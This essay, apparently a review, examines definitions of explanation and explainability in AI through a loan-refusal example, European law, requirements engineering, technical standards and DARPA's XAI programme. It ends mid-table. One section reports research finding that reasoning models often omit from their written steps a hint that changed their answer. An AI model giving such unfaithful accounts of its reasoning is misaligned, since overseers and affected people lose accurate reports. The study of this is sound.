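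People may want to know how a system produced an output, or what facts about the world would justify it. In 1979, Swartout asked medical students and fellows to try the original digitalis program and say their questions aloud. One asked how the program had calculated a value. Another asked why it wanted to reduce the dose temporarily. The reason was that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. A list of the program's steps would not have helped answer the second question. Similarly, a bank's risk manager might want to know whether small savings predict default, regardless of what the bank's model does. But that information would not tell an applicant why the model refused her.

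XPLAIN falls between the two. Its medical reasons had helped produce the program it justified, so they were faithful to how the program was designed, though not necessarily medically correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) made a similar point about earlier work on MYCIN. Researchers in the 1970s had thought of a rule's explanation as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. Clancey now described it as a "post-hoc design rationale", which helps people understand why someone wrote the rule but does not prove it right.

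A faithful explanation can describe a bad model. Gilpin and colleagues discuss saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Such a map may highlight the name of the hospital on a cancer scan, which reveals that the model has learned to rely on where the scan was taken. Dembinsky and colleagues note that a person who sees an unexpected map can't be sure whether the flaw is in the model or in the method that drew the map. Errors in both could produce a map that looks convincing.

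### Whether a list of features explains

Some critics argue that feature lists and saliency maps may describe the computation well and still not be what most people mean by an explanation. Gilpin and colleagues call "explanation" a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's term for a word that contains several meanings. They argue that researchers switch between a technical sense and the ordinary one, and so produce outputs that satisfy a technical definition but don't serve the purpose people wanted them for. If a self-driving car hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian, a developer may want to know how the system interpreted its inputs, but the passenger would not learn from this that the manoeuvre saved someone's life.

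In *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) say that the word "explanation" has acquired a different meaning in AI. They think people ordinarily expect an explainer to understand what it explains. A saliency map only identifies the pixels that contributed most to the model's output, regardless of what the image shows. They consider such maps "hints" that are useful for debugging.

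Miller objects that much work in XAI stops at causal attribution, the search for causes, and never selects or communicates the causes that matter to the person who asked. In AI, the search is often the easiest part. By Miller's standard, even a complete and accurate printout of how the bank's software reached its decision might not be an explanation for the applicant.

Miller's own example shows that a single feature can be enough for an explanation. In an imagined dialogue, a user asks why a program labelled an image as a spider instead of a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. This works because the user supplied an alternative and already knows what legs are. A bank's answer that "your balance was too low" could work in the same way. A list of 100 inputs probably wouldn't, and nor would one input with a name that only the bank's statisticians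 understand. The claim that feature lists don't explain therefore holds only for lists that nobody has fitted to a question.

People's satisfaction can't determine which content counts as an explanation. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 finding by Langer that people accept "placebic" information, which has the grammatical form of an explanation but no content. For example, some loan applicants might accept "we refused your loan because we were unable to approve it". Other people are hard to satisfy with any amount of content. Atakishiyev and colleagues recall a 1983 BBC interview in which a reporter asked Richard Feynman why magnets repel each other. Feynman replied that the right answer depended on what the reporter already knew, and that each answer could prompt another question.

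Some researchers have tried to write a definition that covers all these uses. Verma, Lingenfelder and Klakow found this difficult in *Defining Explanation in an AI Context* (2020) because the everyday word "explanation" combines perspectives from psychology, philosophy and cognitive science. They describe their definition as "ambitious and challenging to apply".

### The XAI Handbook's answer

Palacio and colleagues separate explanation from interpretation in their *XAI Handbook*. They define an explanation as a description of facts about a model, such as the value of a parameter or a gradient, and an interpretation as the meaning assigned to that description. For example, an explanation might report high Shapley values for the pixels on a chicken's beak, while the claim that the model has correctly detected the beak and associates it with chickens is an interpretation.

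For the loan, the explanation could be that each extra thousand dollars in the account adds one point. The interpretation might be that the model favours people who could keep up their payments if they lost their jobs. The explanation could be correct even if the interpretation is wrong, for instance if the model gives weight to savings only because older customers tend to have more. People can check the two separately. They also have to agree on how to read the description, including what the colours on a heat map mean.

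This separation is useful, but it leaves most of the dispute unresolved. Many people would say that the part about losing a job is the explanation and the part about points is only data. The *Handbook*'s full definition also requires the description to make something easier for a person to understand. A heat map that nobody can interpret would not qualify, so whether something counts as an explanation still depends partly on interpretation. A correct description of an approximate model may also be wrong about the original model, so faithfulness remains a separate question.

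Dembinsky and colleagues adopt the *Handbook*'s terminology in their review of 362 publications. They use "explanation" for the process that examines a model, such as the algorithm that draws a heat map, and "explanans" for the heat map itself. The terms are therefore workable in a large review, but their use here doesn't show that the wider field has accepted them, because two of the reviewers, Lucieri and Dengel, also worked on the *Handbook*. The reviewers don't always follow the terminology. Their abstract describes XAI as providing "human-understandable explanations of model behavior", which uses "explanations" for outputs rather than processes.

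### What European law requires

European law already gives loan applicants a right to certain content, although researchers have not agreed on what counts as an explanation. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble, and lawyers long disputed whether the GDPR created a right to an explanation.

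The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The case concerned an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone operator had turned away. The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach a result such as a credit profile.

The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A letter that only justifies the refusal would fail, because it does not describe how the bank used the applicant's data. The approximate rule would probably fail too, since the bank did not apply it. The causal account would work well for the simple scoring formula but would be hard to write for a complex model. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. It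 suggested that a company might tell people how far a change in their personal data would have changed the result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, although the court did not require them.

Such statements can reveal what a company wants to keep secret. Martens and colleagues note that a bank reveals its threshold if it tells an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have secured the loan. The court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the person may see.

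French law specifies the content in more detail, but only for decisions by public bodies. Under a 2016 act, people can ask how far an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, which data it processed and where that data came from. They can also ask which operations it carried out and which parameters it used, with their weights where appropriate.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching a decision and of the decision's "main elements". It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including creditworthiness assessments. None of the five letters fully meets it, because none states whether a loan officer reviewed the score or simply accepted it. But "main elements" seems to require less detail about the computation than the court's reading of the GDPR does. A short list of features with a sentence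 about the system's role might be enough, but the Act doesn't define "clear and meaningful explanations" or "main elements".

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 of the EU AI Act also applies when a person decides on the basis of a system's output. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

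The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, generally applies from 2 August 2026 and sets no separate date for Article 86. But the article depends on the Act's classification of high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on that classification, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. If those rules were postponed, a lender could argue that Article 86 did not yet cover its model, even though the article was in force. The applicant could still rely on Article 15 of the GDPR if the lender's refusal was fully automated.

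## Explainability as a property of a system

European law entitles a refused loan applicant to an explanation, but the bank has to choose its software before anyone applies, so it needs to know in advance whether the system's decisions will be explainable, and to whom. The most formal definitions of explainability as a system property come from requirements engineers, who specify what software must do before anyone builds it. They treat explainability as a non-functional requirement, like speed or security, which concerns how well a system works rather than which tasks it performs.

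### The variables

Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, define explainability in terms of explanation, a pattern that later definitions follow. In their account, a representation of some information explains an explanandum (the thing to be explained) to a target group if processing the representation makes any representative member of that group understand the explanandum. A system is explainable if some means can produce such an explanation. Under this definition, calling a system explainable requires specifying what needs explaining and to whom.

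Their example is a car navigation system that takes the driver off the freeway and back onto it at the next opportunity. It does this because a traffic message reported an accident. The message log contains that information, but an average driver can't read it, so the log is an explanation for an engineer but not for the driver. A symbol on the map would be an explanation for the driver. One driver who can't read maps doesn't change this, because the definition refers to representative members of the group.

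Later definitions add more variables. The table lists them all, with values for the applicant who had $4,000 in her account and needed $14,000.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| S | the system | the bank's credit model and the software around it |
| X | the explanandum | the refusal |
| Y | the aspect of X in question | the part that her balance played |
| I | the information | her balance was $4,000, and $14,000 would have been enough |
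| E | the explanation | the letter |
| G | the target group | applicants with no training in statistics |
| R | a representative of the group | an applicant with typical knowledge and skills |
| A | the addressee | the 32-year-old applicant |
| M | the means of producing the explanation | a program that changes her figures and reruns the model |
| C | the context | she reads the letter at home and wants to decide what to do |
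| θ | the goal | that she can contest the refusal or do better next time |

Köhl and colleagues published a fuller version later in 2019. *Exploring Explainability* (Chazette, Brunotte and Speith, 2021) based a definition on a review of 229 papers and a workshop with six philosophers and psychologists. The papers differed on what a system should explain. Some focused on its reasoning or internal parameters, and others on its intentions, its accuracy or its information about the user. Chazette and colleagues concluded that explainability has several complementary definitions, and wrote an abstract one with blanks for each project to fill in.

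*A Conceptual Framework for Explainability Requirements in Software-Intensive Systems* (Bersani, Camilli and colleagues, 2023) added levels of explainability. At the lowest level, a system does not account for the need for explanations. At the second, it detects the need and collects relevant data. At the third, it explains single cases, and at the fourth, it explains its average behaviour. Schwammberger, Mirandola and Wenninghoff added a goal in 2024. In August 2026, Leue and colleagues compared these definitions and proposed a unified one.

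| Definition of an explainable system | Filled in for the loan |
|---|---|
| Köhl and colleagues | The search program can write a letter that makes any typical applicant, reading it at home, understand the refusal with respect to her balance. |
| Chazette and colleagues | By giving the applicant the two figures, the search program enables her to understand the refusal when she reads them at home. |
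| Bersani and colleagues | In its operating context, the bank's system can use the search program to write a letter that makes the refusal interpretable by applicants. |
| Schwammberger, Mirandola and Wenninghoff | The bank's system can use the search program to write a letter that makes the refusal understandable to applicants, with respect to the goal of contesting it. |
| Leue and colleagues | The letter-writing system can use the search program to write a letter that contributes to a typical applicant's understanding of the credit model's refusal, with the goal that she can contest it. The refusal and the letter each have their own context. |

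The definitions do not use symbols consistently. For example, E stands for the explainer in the definition by Chazette and colleagues and for the explanation in the others.

### How much understanding, and for what

The definitions use stronger or weaker verbs for what an explanation must do. Suppose the applicant learns from the letter that her balance was too low, but still doesn't know why the bank cares about balances. The letter may not meet a definition that requires an explanation to make her understand the refusal, but it meets one that only requires it to contribute to her understanding. "Enables", the verb Chazette and colleagues chose, lies in between, because a letter can enable an applicant to understand the refusal even if she throws it away unread.

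Leue and colleagues prefer "contributes" because people rarely understand something after a single message. They regard explaining as an exchange that continues until the need is met. That is realistic, but the word makes the definition very easy to satisfy. "A computer made this decision" contributes a little to the applicant's understanding, so a system that could print only this sentence would count as explainable. The stricter verb is too demanding, since few letters make every typical reader understand a decision fully. An engineer could avoid both problems by listing the questions that a reader should be able to answer after reading the explanation.

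A goal could partly determine what the applicant needs to understand. She needs to know which figures the bank used if she wants to find a mistake and contest the refusal, and what to change if she wants to apply again. The 2024 definition can be read this way, because it requires understanding "with respect to" a goal. The unified definition says only that an explanation has a goal, not that anyone must reach it, so a letter meant to increase trust would qualify as an explanation even if it made every reader suspicious.

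### One system or two

Several definitions allow one system to explain another. Bohlender and Köhl wrote in 2019 that the means of explaining a system could be another system or a human expert, and gave the example of a manual written by engineers. Bersani and colleagues also allow an outside expert or system. Leue and colleagues say that their definition departs from all earlier ones by allowing one system to explain another, but its new element is a separate symbol for each system and for the context of each.

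Their proposition also defines an explainable system as one that can produce an explanation of something in a second system. Taken literally, this makes the bank's letter-writing software explainable, rather than the credit model it explains. Later in the same paper, their first requirement is that the system being explained must be explainable, which is the usual meaning. A bank that bought software under the first definition could get excellent letters but still be able to explain little about its credit model.

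When the two systems are the same, these researchers call the system self-explainable. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, a June 2026 review of software that changes its own behaviour while it runs, defines self-explainability more narrowly, as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. This would exclude a printed manual. Of the 105 studies the review covers, only 56 define explainability even implicitly, and 24 fit its definition of self-explainability.

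### Whether an explanation has to be correct

*From Explanation Correctness to Explanation Goodness* (Schwammberger, 2024) describes how a machine could produce an explanation that engineers can verify. In its example, a robot vacuum cleaner stops abruptly. The robot's software contains a tree that links each action to possible reasons, which engineers have extracted from the design documents. The path for this event links the emergency brake to an obstacle and an obscured sensor, and another step turns that path into a sentence for the owner. The explanation is correct if it follows from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings, and good if it also measurably helps the people who receive it.

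A statement can be correct in this sense without being relevant. "The cleaner has two wheels" may also follow from the design documents. Similarly, the spell in the salt example was part of a valid deduction but explained nothing. The requirement that an explanation should help people understand has to exclude such statements.

Leue and colleagues first define an explanation without mentioning truth. At the end of their paper, they revise the definition to include only "provably correct" information that measurably contributes to understanding. They support this change with two imagined traffic scenarios. In one, an ambulance driver asks a traffic management system how to get through a busy junction quickly and safely, and a wrong answer could be dangerous. They concede that an explanation doesn't have to be correct, but they want correctness in the definition because explanations based on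 false information are undesirable.

That is a reason to require correct explanations, but a weak reason to say that incorrect ones aren't explanations at all. Engineers who test a letter-writing program need to be able to say that it produced a wrong explanation. Schwammberger's earlier approach allows this because it defines correct and good explanations separately. The proof requirement may also be too strict for the ambulance scenario that is meant to support it. The ambulance's route depends on a model of the system's surroundings, and Leue and colleagues accept that such models can't be completely correct because they always simplify.

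Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, take the opposite view, that a false explanation is still an explanation. They point out that science has produced high-quality explanations that were wrong. They also treat explainability as a property of information rather than of a system, defining it as "the potential of information to be used for explaining". Under this definition, the bank's two figures would be explainable, because a clerk could use them to write one letter to the applicant and a different one to a regulator.

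Bohlender and Köhl take a middle position. They use "information" only for what is true, which excludes invented reasons, but they don't require proof. Their position seems the most workable of the three for a bank, which can check the claim about $14,000 by running the model once with the new balance, without proving anything about the model in general.

### Four meanings of context

These researchers all use the word "context", but they mean different things by it. In the keyword study by Zhang and colleagues, it mostly means the kind of technology involved, since its keywords include "system", "model" and "AI". For Chazette and colleagues, it is a situation in which a person, a system, a task and an environment interact, and time pressure and high stakes can change it. By this definition, the applicant reading at home and a loan officer with a queue of customers are in different contexts,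 even if both ask about the same model.

Bersani and colleagues use "context" to mean the things around a system that affect what it does. In their example, a hospital robot and a nurse both need the same medical kit, and the nurse wants to know why the robot is likely to get there first. The context consists of measurable factors such as their speeds, starting positions and the robot's battery charge. The explanation describes how these factors affect the outcome. In the loan example, the corresponding factors are the applicant's income and balance, which would count as content in the keyword study. Two researchers could therefore agree that an explanation must take context into account, even if one meant the reader's circumstances and the other meant the causes of the decision.

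Leue and colleagues distinguish the context of the event from the context of the explanation. In their example, Bob tries to order coffee from a smart machine and gives up. He later learns from a phone app that the machine was being cleaned. Similarly, the bank's model might refuse the applicant on Monday night, and she might read the letter on Thursday. If the bank updates its model on Wednesday, a program that runs the new model could give her a figure unrelated to Monday's refusal.

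Leue and colleagues also use the two contexts to define whether an explanation happens before, during or after the event. They call an explanation given after the event post-hoc even if it comes directly from the model, as when a clerk works through the scoring formula for the applicant on Thursday.

Context can also include most of the other variables. Leue and colleagues count the explainee and the explanandum as part of it, and suggest that the goal might belong there too. A programmer can then learn almost nothing from the requirement "explanations shall suit the context" alone.

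### A system that only an auditor can explain

Suppose the bank's software produces no explanations, but an outside auditor who has studied the code can explain any refusal. Under Bohlender and Köhl's definition, the system is explainable, with the auditor as the means, but not self-explainable. Bersani and colleagues would agree. Leue and colleagues require the explainer to be a system, so whether the software is explainable under their definition depends on whether a person using a computer counts as a system.

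Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2022) discuss a similar case in *Explainable software systems*, an extension of their earlier paper. A diagnostic system shows its findings to a patient, who can't interpret them until a physician explains them. They say their definition allows the physician to be the explainer. But because they focus on self-explainable systems, they would call this system explainable only if the physician is the intended audience. A system meant for patients would have to explain itself to patients.

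Under the broader reading, a system can stop being explainable without any change to its software, if the auditor retires and nobody else understands the code. That is acceptable if explainability describes a relation between a system and the people around it. But the broader reading is less useful for comparing two products, because a bank would want to know which one needs the rarer expert. Naming the means of explanation in each requirement solves this, for example by specifying "explainable by our own staff" or "explainable by its inventor".

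### A simple model that is too large to follow

*On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) warns that models made of rules can grow until users can't comprehend them. It adds that a large decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though people often call decision trees and weighted sums easy to understand.

Suppose the bank uses a decision tree in which every application passes through 20 yes-or-no questions. Such a tree can have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 endpoints. Nobody could understand the whole tree, but anyone could follow the 20 answers that led to one refusal. The formal definitions handle this case well, because under them the system is explainable with respect to the single refusal but not with respect to how it treats applicants in general.

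A weighted sum with 10,000 inputs is harder to explain. Each step is still a multiplication, but every input affects every score, so no short path leads to the refusal. A letter could name the five largest contributions, but these might account for only a small part of the score. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) distinguishes two limits. An explanation may cover only part of what happens between input and output, say 70%, and even a sound explanation may be too complex for its audience. The bank can account for more of the score only by making the letter more complex.

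### An explanation that satisfies and is false

Suppose a bank's letters give an invented reason, but applicants find them clear and helpful. Whether the system counts as explainable depends on how the bank measures understanding. Bersani and colleagues require the quality of an explanation to reach a threshold that the recipients choose. They suggest, for example, a rating from 1 to 5 with a threshold of 4. If applicants rated the false letters 4.3 on average, the system would meet this requirement.

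Bohlender and Köhl reject this because feeling that one understands is not enough. They suggest measuring effects, such as whether an engineer can fix a bug after reading the explanation, but add that an engineer who is given the fix may succeed without understanding the bug. Similarly, an applicant who raises her balance to $14,000 and gets the loan has followed an instruction and may know nothing else about the model. A better test would ask her to predict the model's decisions on other applications, since false letters would lead her to wrong predictions.

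### A language model that describes its own reasoning

A large language model's explanations of its own decisions may not be faithful, even though the model looks like the ideal self-explainable system. If the bank used one to assess applications, the same model could produce a fluent letter explaining a decision within seconds, whether or not the letter reflected how the model had reached it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, mention in those steps what influenced their answers. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers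 checked whether the written steps mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

A contrastive explanation should identify the hint because it was the factor that changed the answer, although an omission is not quite a false statement and hints of this kind are artificial. If a loan officer's note had tipped the model towards refusal, a letter that discussed only income and savings would leave out the one thing the applicant could contest.

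Plunkett and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as apartments, loans and holidays. They assigned random weights to the attributes of each option so that a model could not infer its preferences from common sense. The models could still report the weights they had learned with some accuracy, and further training made their reports more accurate.

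Language models can sometimes describe what drives their decisions, but a reader can't tell from the text when they are doing so. The formal definitions don't deal with this well because they require only that a system be "able" to produce an explanation, and a model that names the decisive factor a quarter of the time is in some sense able to. Bohlender and Köhl come closest to the missing condition. They remark, outside their definition, that the means of producing an explanation must be a reliable source of information about what is being explained, and probably needs deep access to the system's internals. A language model's output comes from those internals but doesn't necessarily describe them.

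### Separating explainability from interpretability

Researchers who distinguish explainability from interpretability differ partly because they apply the term "interpretability" to different things. Some apply it to the model, in line with the convention of calling a model "interpretable" only if a person can follow it directly. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) takes this view and defines explainability as the ability to provide insight even when the exact logic is too complex to trace. The sum with 10,000 inputs could therefore be explainable without being interpretable.

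Saeed and Omlin treat interpretability as a property of the explanation, not the model. They define it as the degree to which an explanation's insights make sense given what the audience already knows. If the bank sends the applicant a chart of Shapley values, its system has provided an explanation, but not one that is very interpretable to her.

Zhong defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from a model, an event or an account of either. Explaining means giving someone else such an account. An analyst at the bank interprets the model and explains the refusal, and the applicant then interprets the explanation. Zhong stresses that the two words describe different activities, not two groups of AI systems.

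Other definitions barely distinguish explainability from interpretability. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) uses the two terms interchangeably and defines interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in understandable terms to a human. Leue and colleagues define the terms separately, but it is hard to think of a system that would meet one definition and not the other. They define interpretability as a system's ability to provide meaning in understandable terms, and explainability as its ability to provide information that helps a human understand.

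*The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) makes explainability the more demanding property. Users must be able to understand the decisions of the model and of its parts, including what the parameters represent. By that standard, a neural network that comes with a good letter writer is not explainable, although it would be under most of the other definitions.

Zhong's definition has the advantage of covering both the analyst and the applicant, who face different difficulties. But for a bank comparing products, the definition that treats interpretability as a property of the model is more practical, because it distinguishes a formula that staff can check by hand from a system that needs a second program to explain it.

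### Whether neural networks are already explainable

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2021) argue in *What Is Interpretability?* that neural networks have been explainable all along. They apply four familiar philosophical accounts of explanation, including Hempel and Oppenheim's deductive model, and find that all four fit neural networks as they would any other scientific phenomenon. The deductive version runs roughly as follows:

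1. An explanation deduces the explanandum from conditions and laws.
2. For any output, someone can write down the input, the network's weights and the rules by which it combines them.
3. The output follows from these.
4. Nothing in the account limits how long or complicated the deduction may be.
5. So the output has an explanation, even if nobody can take it in.

On this view, people who call a network unexplainable have confused explaining with understanding. They lack an interpretation, which Erasmus and colleagues define as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

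The scoring formula's arithmetic explains why the applicant fell short, which makes the argument look plausible. A network with 100 million weights does much the same kind of arithmetic, but checking it at one multiplication per second, without stopping, would take a person more than three years.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accepts much of this but distinguishes valid explanations from good ones. Every network has what the paper calls a "straightforward explanation", which is the record of every computation the network performs on an input. This record is a valid explanation because it describes causes inside the model and experiments could prove it false. It is not a good one, because researchers want something compact and useful, stated in terms of the concepts the network learned. The companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025),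 holds that a trained network that generalises already contains explanations of this better kind, and that researchers have to uncover them.

The requirements engineers' stronger reply is that, under Bohlender and Köhl's definition, something a group cannot process doesn't count as an explanation for that group. The full record might explain a network to another computer, but not to a loan applicant. This is the old disagreement between Hempel and Oppenheim, who left the audience out of the definition, and the philosophers who put it in. Erasmus and colleagues are right that complexity does not make a deduction invalid, but their sense of "explainable" is useless as a requirement because every deterministic program would satisfy it. A bank that asked suppliers for an explainable system could not reject any of them on that basis.

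### What the technical standards require

ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI vocabulary from 2022, is one of two standards that define explainability for industry. It defines explainability as the property of an AI system to express the important factors that influence its results in a way that humans can understand. A note adds that this should answer the question "why?" without arguing that the system took the best course of action, which separates explanation from justification. The definition specifies the content of an explanation and a very general audience (humans), but no goal or context. Read literally, it requires the system itself to express the factors, so a system that only an auditor can explain would not qualify.

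IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines explainability as the extent to which a stakeholder can readily interpret and understand the information made available to them. Its definition of transparency includes honesty, so a clear but false letter from a bank could score well on explainability and still violate the standard. The standard also sets separate levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators. The bank might therefore have to give an investigator a full log and a customer a short message.

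A programmer can't tell from either definition when the work is finished. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), a guideline for writing explainability requirements, calls for each requirement to specify who needs the explanation, in what context, in what form, at what level of detail, and how to check the result. For the loan, a requirement might read: "Within one day of an automated refusal, the system shall tell the applicant, in fewer than 100 words, one change to her figures that would have led to approval. Rerunning the same version of the model with that change must produce an approval. In a trial, at least eight out of ten applicants must be able to say which figure to change and by how much." The rerun tests whether the explanation is true, and the trial tests whether applicants can understand it.

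## Explainable AI as a research programme

The best-known description of explainable AI began as a requirement for a research programme. DARPA, the US military's research agency, wrote it in 2016 to tell bidders what it would fund. Later authors quoted it as a definition, and its mention of trust became part of what many people take "explainable AI" to mean. The term is older than the programme and first referred to something much narrower.

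### A feature of an army training game

The survey *XAI for Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the term XAI to van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, who used it in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (2004) for one feature of Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that trained US Army captains. They don't claim to have coined the term, and they present the feature as continuing earlier work on MYCIN and similar systems.

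The player commanded about 120 soldiers in urban combat by giving orders to platoons. The software broke each order into smaller tasks. For an order to clear a building, for example, it sent one squad to secure the perimeter while the others waited to assault the building, floor by floor and room by room. As such software became more complex, players found it harder to see how their orders led to the soldiers' behaviour. Van Lent and colleagues worried that trainees would think their orders made no difference, or blame the software for their own failures.

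After a mission, the player could replay it, click on a soldier and choose from five questions about the platoon's mission, progress, organisation, number of soldiers and ammunition. The software answered by filling in a prepared sentence, such as "2nd platoon's mission is clear building." None of the questions began with "why". The system couldn't explain why a squad should secure the perimeter before the assault because nobody had given it the reason, just as nobody had given MYCIN the reason for its rule about tetracycline.

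Early versions also explained what squads and smaller teams were doing. The developers removed these explanations, partly to keep captains focused on their platoons and partly because they revealed behaviour that didn't match army doctrine. The game was supposed to teach that doctrine, so explaining the software accurately could have undermined the training.

Nobody had yet tested whether the explanations helped. The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003, and 60% of the soldiers thought it had high training value, but the published results included nothing about the explanations.

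### How a programme's goal became a definition

DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016. The call cited van Lent and colleagues' paper as part of the early work on explaining systems that reasoned with readable symbols. Machine learning had since overtaken those systems because it worked better, but its models were harder to explain.

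According to the call, XAI aimed to create machine-learning techniques that produce explainable models. Combined with effective explanation techniques, these models would enable end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. Here, XAI is the name of a funding programme, and the goals are DARPA's goals for the research it funded.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat a shorter version, by the programme's manager David Gunning, as a definition of XAI. Gunning's version begins "XAI will create", which suits a programme about to start but is odd in a definition of a field. It also omits the explainable models and explanation techniques, so only the goals distinguish XAI from the rest of machine learning.

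*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reports that the agency defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in the future. Trust and management are not part of this definition. By 2019, at least, DARPA therefore kept its definition separate from its goals, although people often cite it for defining explainable AI by those goals.

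Gunning and Aha add that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted to make AI understandable through effective explanations and was interested in the psychology of explanation.

DARPA's intended users help explain these goals. One was an intelligence analyst whose software recommends items for investigation. Many of the recommendations are false alarms, so an analyst who accepted them all would not be trusting the software appropriately. Another was an operator who has to decide when to send an autonomous vehicle on a mission. In slides for prospective bidders, Gunning listed questions such users might ask, including "Why did you do that?", "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?"

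### What DARPA funded

DARPA described three strategies for making models more explainable. "Deep explanation" meant changing neural networks so that they learn features that are easier to explain, or training a second network to generate explanations. "Interpretable models" meant learning simpler, more structured or causal models. "Model induction" meant treating a model as a black box and experimenting on it to infer an approximate model that people can understand, as LIME does. DARPA's call cites LIME as existing work, so the programme is very unlikely to have funded its invention, although *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, describes LIME as a technique the programme funded.

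In its slides for bidders, DARPA anticipated 8 to 12 development teams, each costing about $800,000 to $2 million a year. It chose 11, which at those rates would have cost between $35 million and $88 million over four years. It also funded a team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition to study the psychology of explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results.

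The teams produced very different kinds of explanation. Charles River Analytics systematically added and removed concepts, recorded the effects on a neural network, and turned the resulting causal model into a narrative. Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts, so that its system could identify the two wheels and handlebars that had led it to recognise a bicycle. A team at Rutgers University selected the training examples that would best teach a user how a model made its decisions.

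Some of the work didn't need a user. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used algorithms developed for explanation to check whether an image classifier was relying on the right evidence, and to correct it if it wasn't. According to slides by Matt Turek (2021), who took over the programme from Gunning, this raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on pictures of aircraft. The work counts as explainable AI because of its methods. It would be hard to include under a definition that mentions only DARPA's three goals, because the gains don't require anyone to understand or trust the classifier.

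### How DARPA tested explanations

DARPA's planned experiments had four conditions:

1. People do a task with an explainable system but see no explanations.
2. They use the same system and see an explanation of every recommendation, decision or action.
3. They see only partial explanations.
4. They use a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

Comparing the first two conditions shows what the explanations contribute, because the system is the same in both. Comparing the first and fourth shows whether making the model explainable made it better or worse at the task. An experiment with only the second and fourth conditions could not separate these effects. If people did better with the explainable system, the explanations might have helped them, or the system might have made fewer mistakes.

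The evaluators planned to rate each explanation against set criteria, and to measure how satisfied users were with it and how well they understood the system. They also planned to measure how well users did the task and whether they knew when to trust the system. They could test understanding by asking users to predict what the system would do in new situations. Measuring satisfaction separately meant the evaluators could find that users liked an explanation but still predicted badly.

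DARPA had wanted the teams to compete on common test problems, but it later let them work on a wider range of problems, which made their results harder to compare. The psychology team was supposed to build a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work, but it produced only descriptive models.

About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, 10,800 of them without supervision, for example through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. When the programme ended in 2021, its managers concluded that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. They also thought that much work remained before researchers could measure the effectiveness of explanations well. They had found some evidence that explainability can improve a model's performance, although the programme had started from the assumption that the two were in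 tension.

Reports from individual teams were similarly mixed. Burnett (2021), at Oregon State University, summarises a study that compared four configurations of two kinds of explanation, saliency maps and accounts of the rewards behind an AI's choices. Some configurations had significant strengths, but none was clearly the best. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, by another team in the programme, reports that many agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and hard to explain. These agents had not learned anything stable to explain, so a better explanation method would not have solved the problem.

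### Two later definitions

Adadi and Berrada (2018), in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, call XAI a research field that could improve trust and transparency. Zhang and colleagues cite them for a definition of XAI as "an initiative or effort" to improve the transparency of AI and users' understanding of it. This defines XAI by what researchers are trying to do, without implying that they have succeeded.

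Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call Gunning's wording incomplete because it covers understanding and trust but leaves out other purposes, such as finding causes and ensuring fairness. They identify nine goals in the literature. The last column of the table counts the works they list under each goal, and a work can appear under several.

| Goal | What an explainable model is supposed to do | Works |
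|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | give people information that supports their decisions | 111 |
| Transferability | show where else people could use the model, and its limits | 50 |
| Accessibility | help non-experts take part in improving the model | 31 |
| Confidence | show how stable and reliable the model is | 15 |
| Fairness | reveal bias and unfair treatment | 14 |
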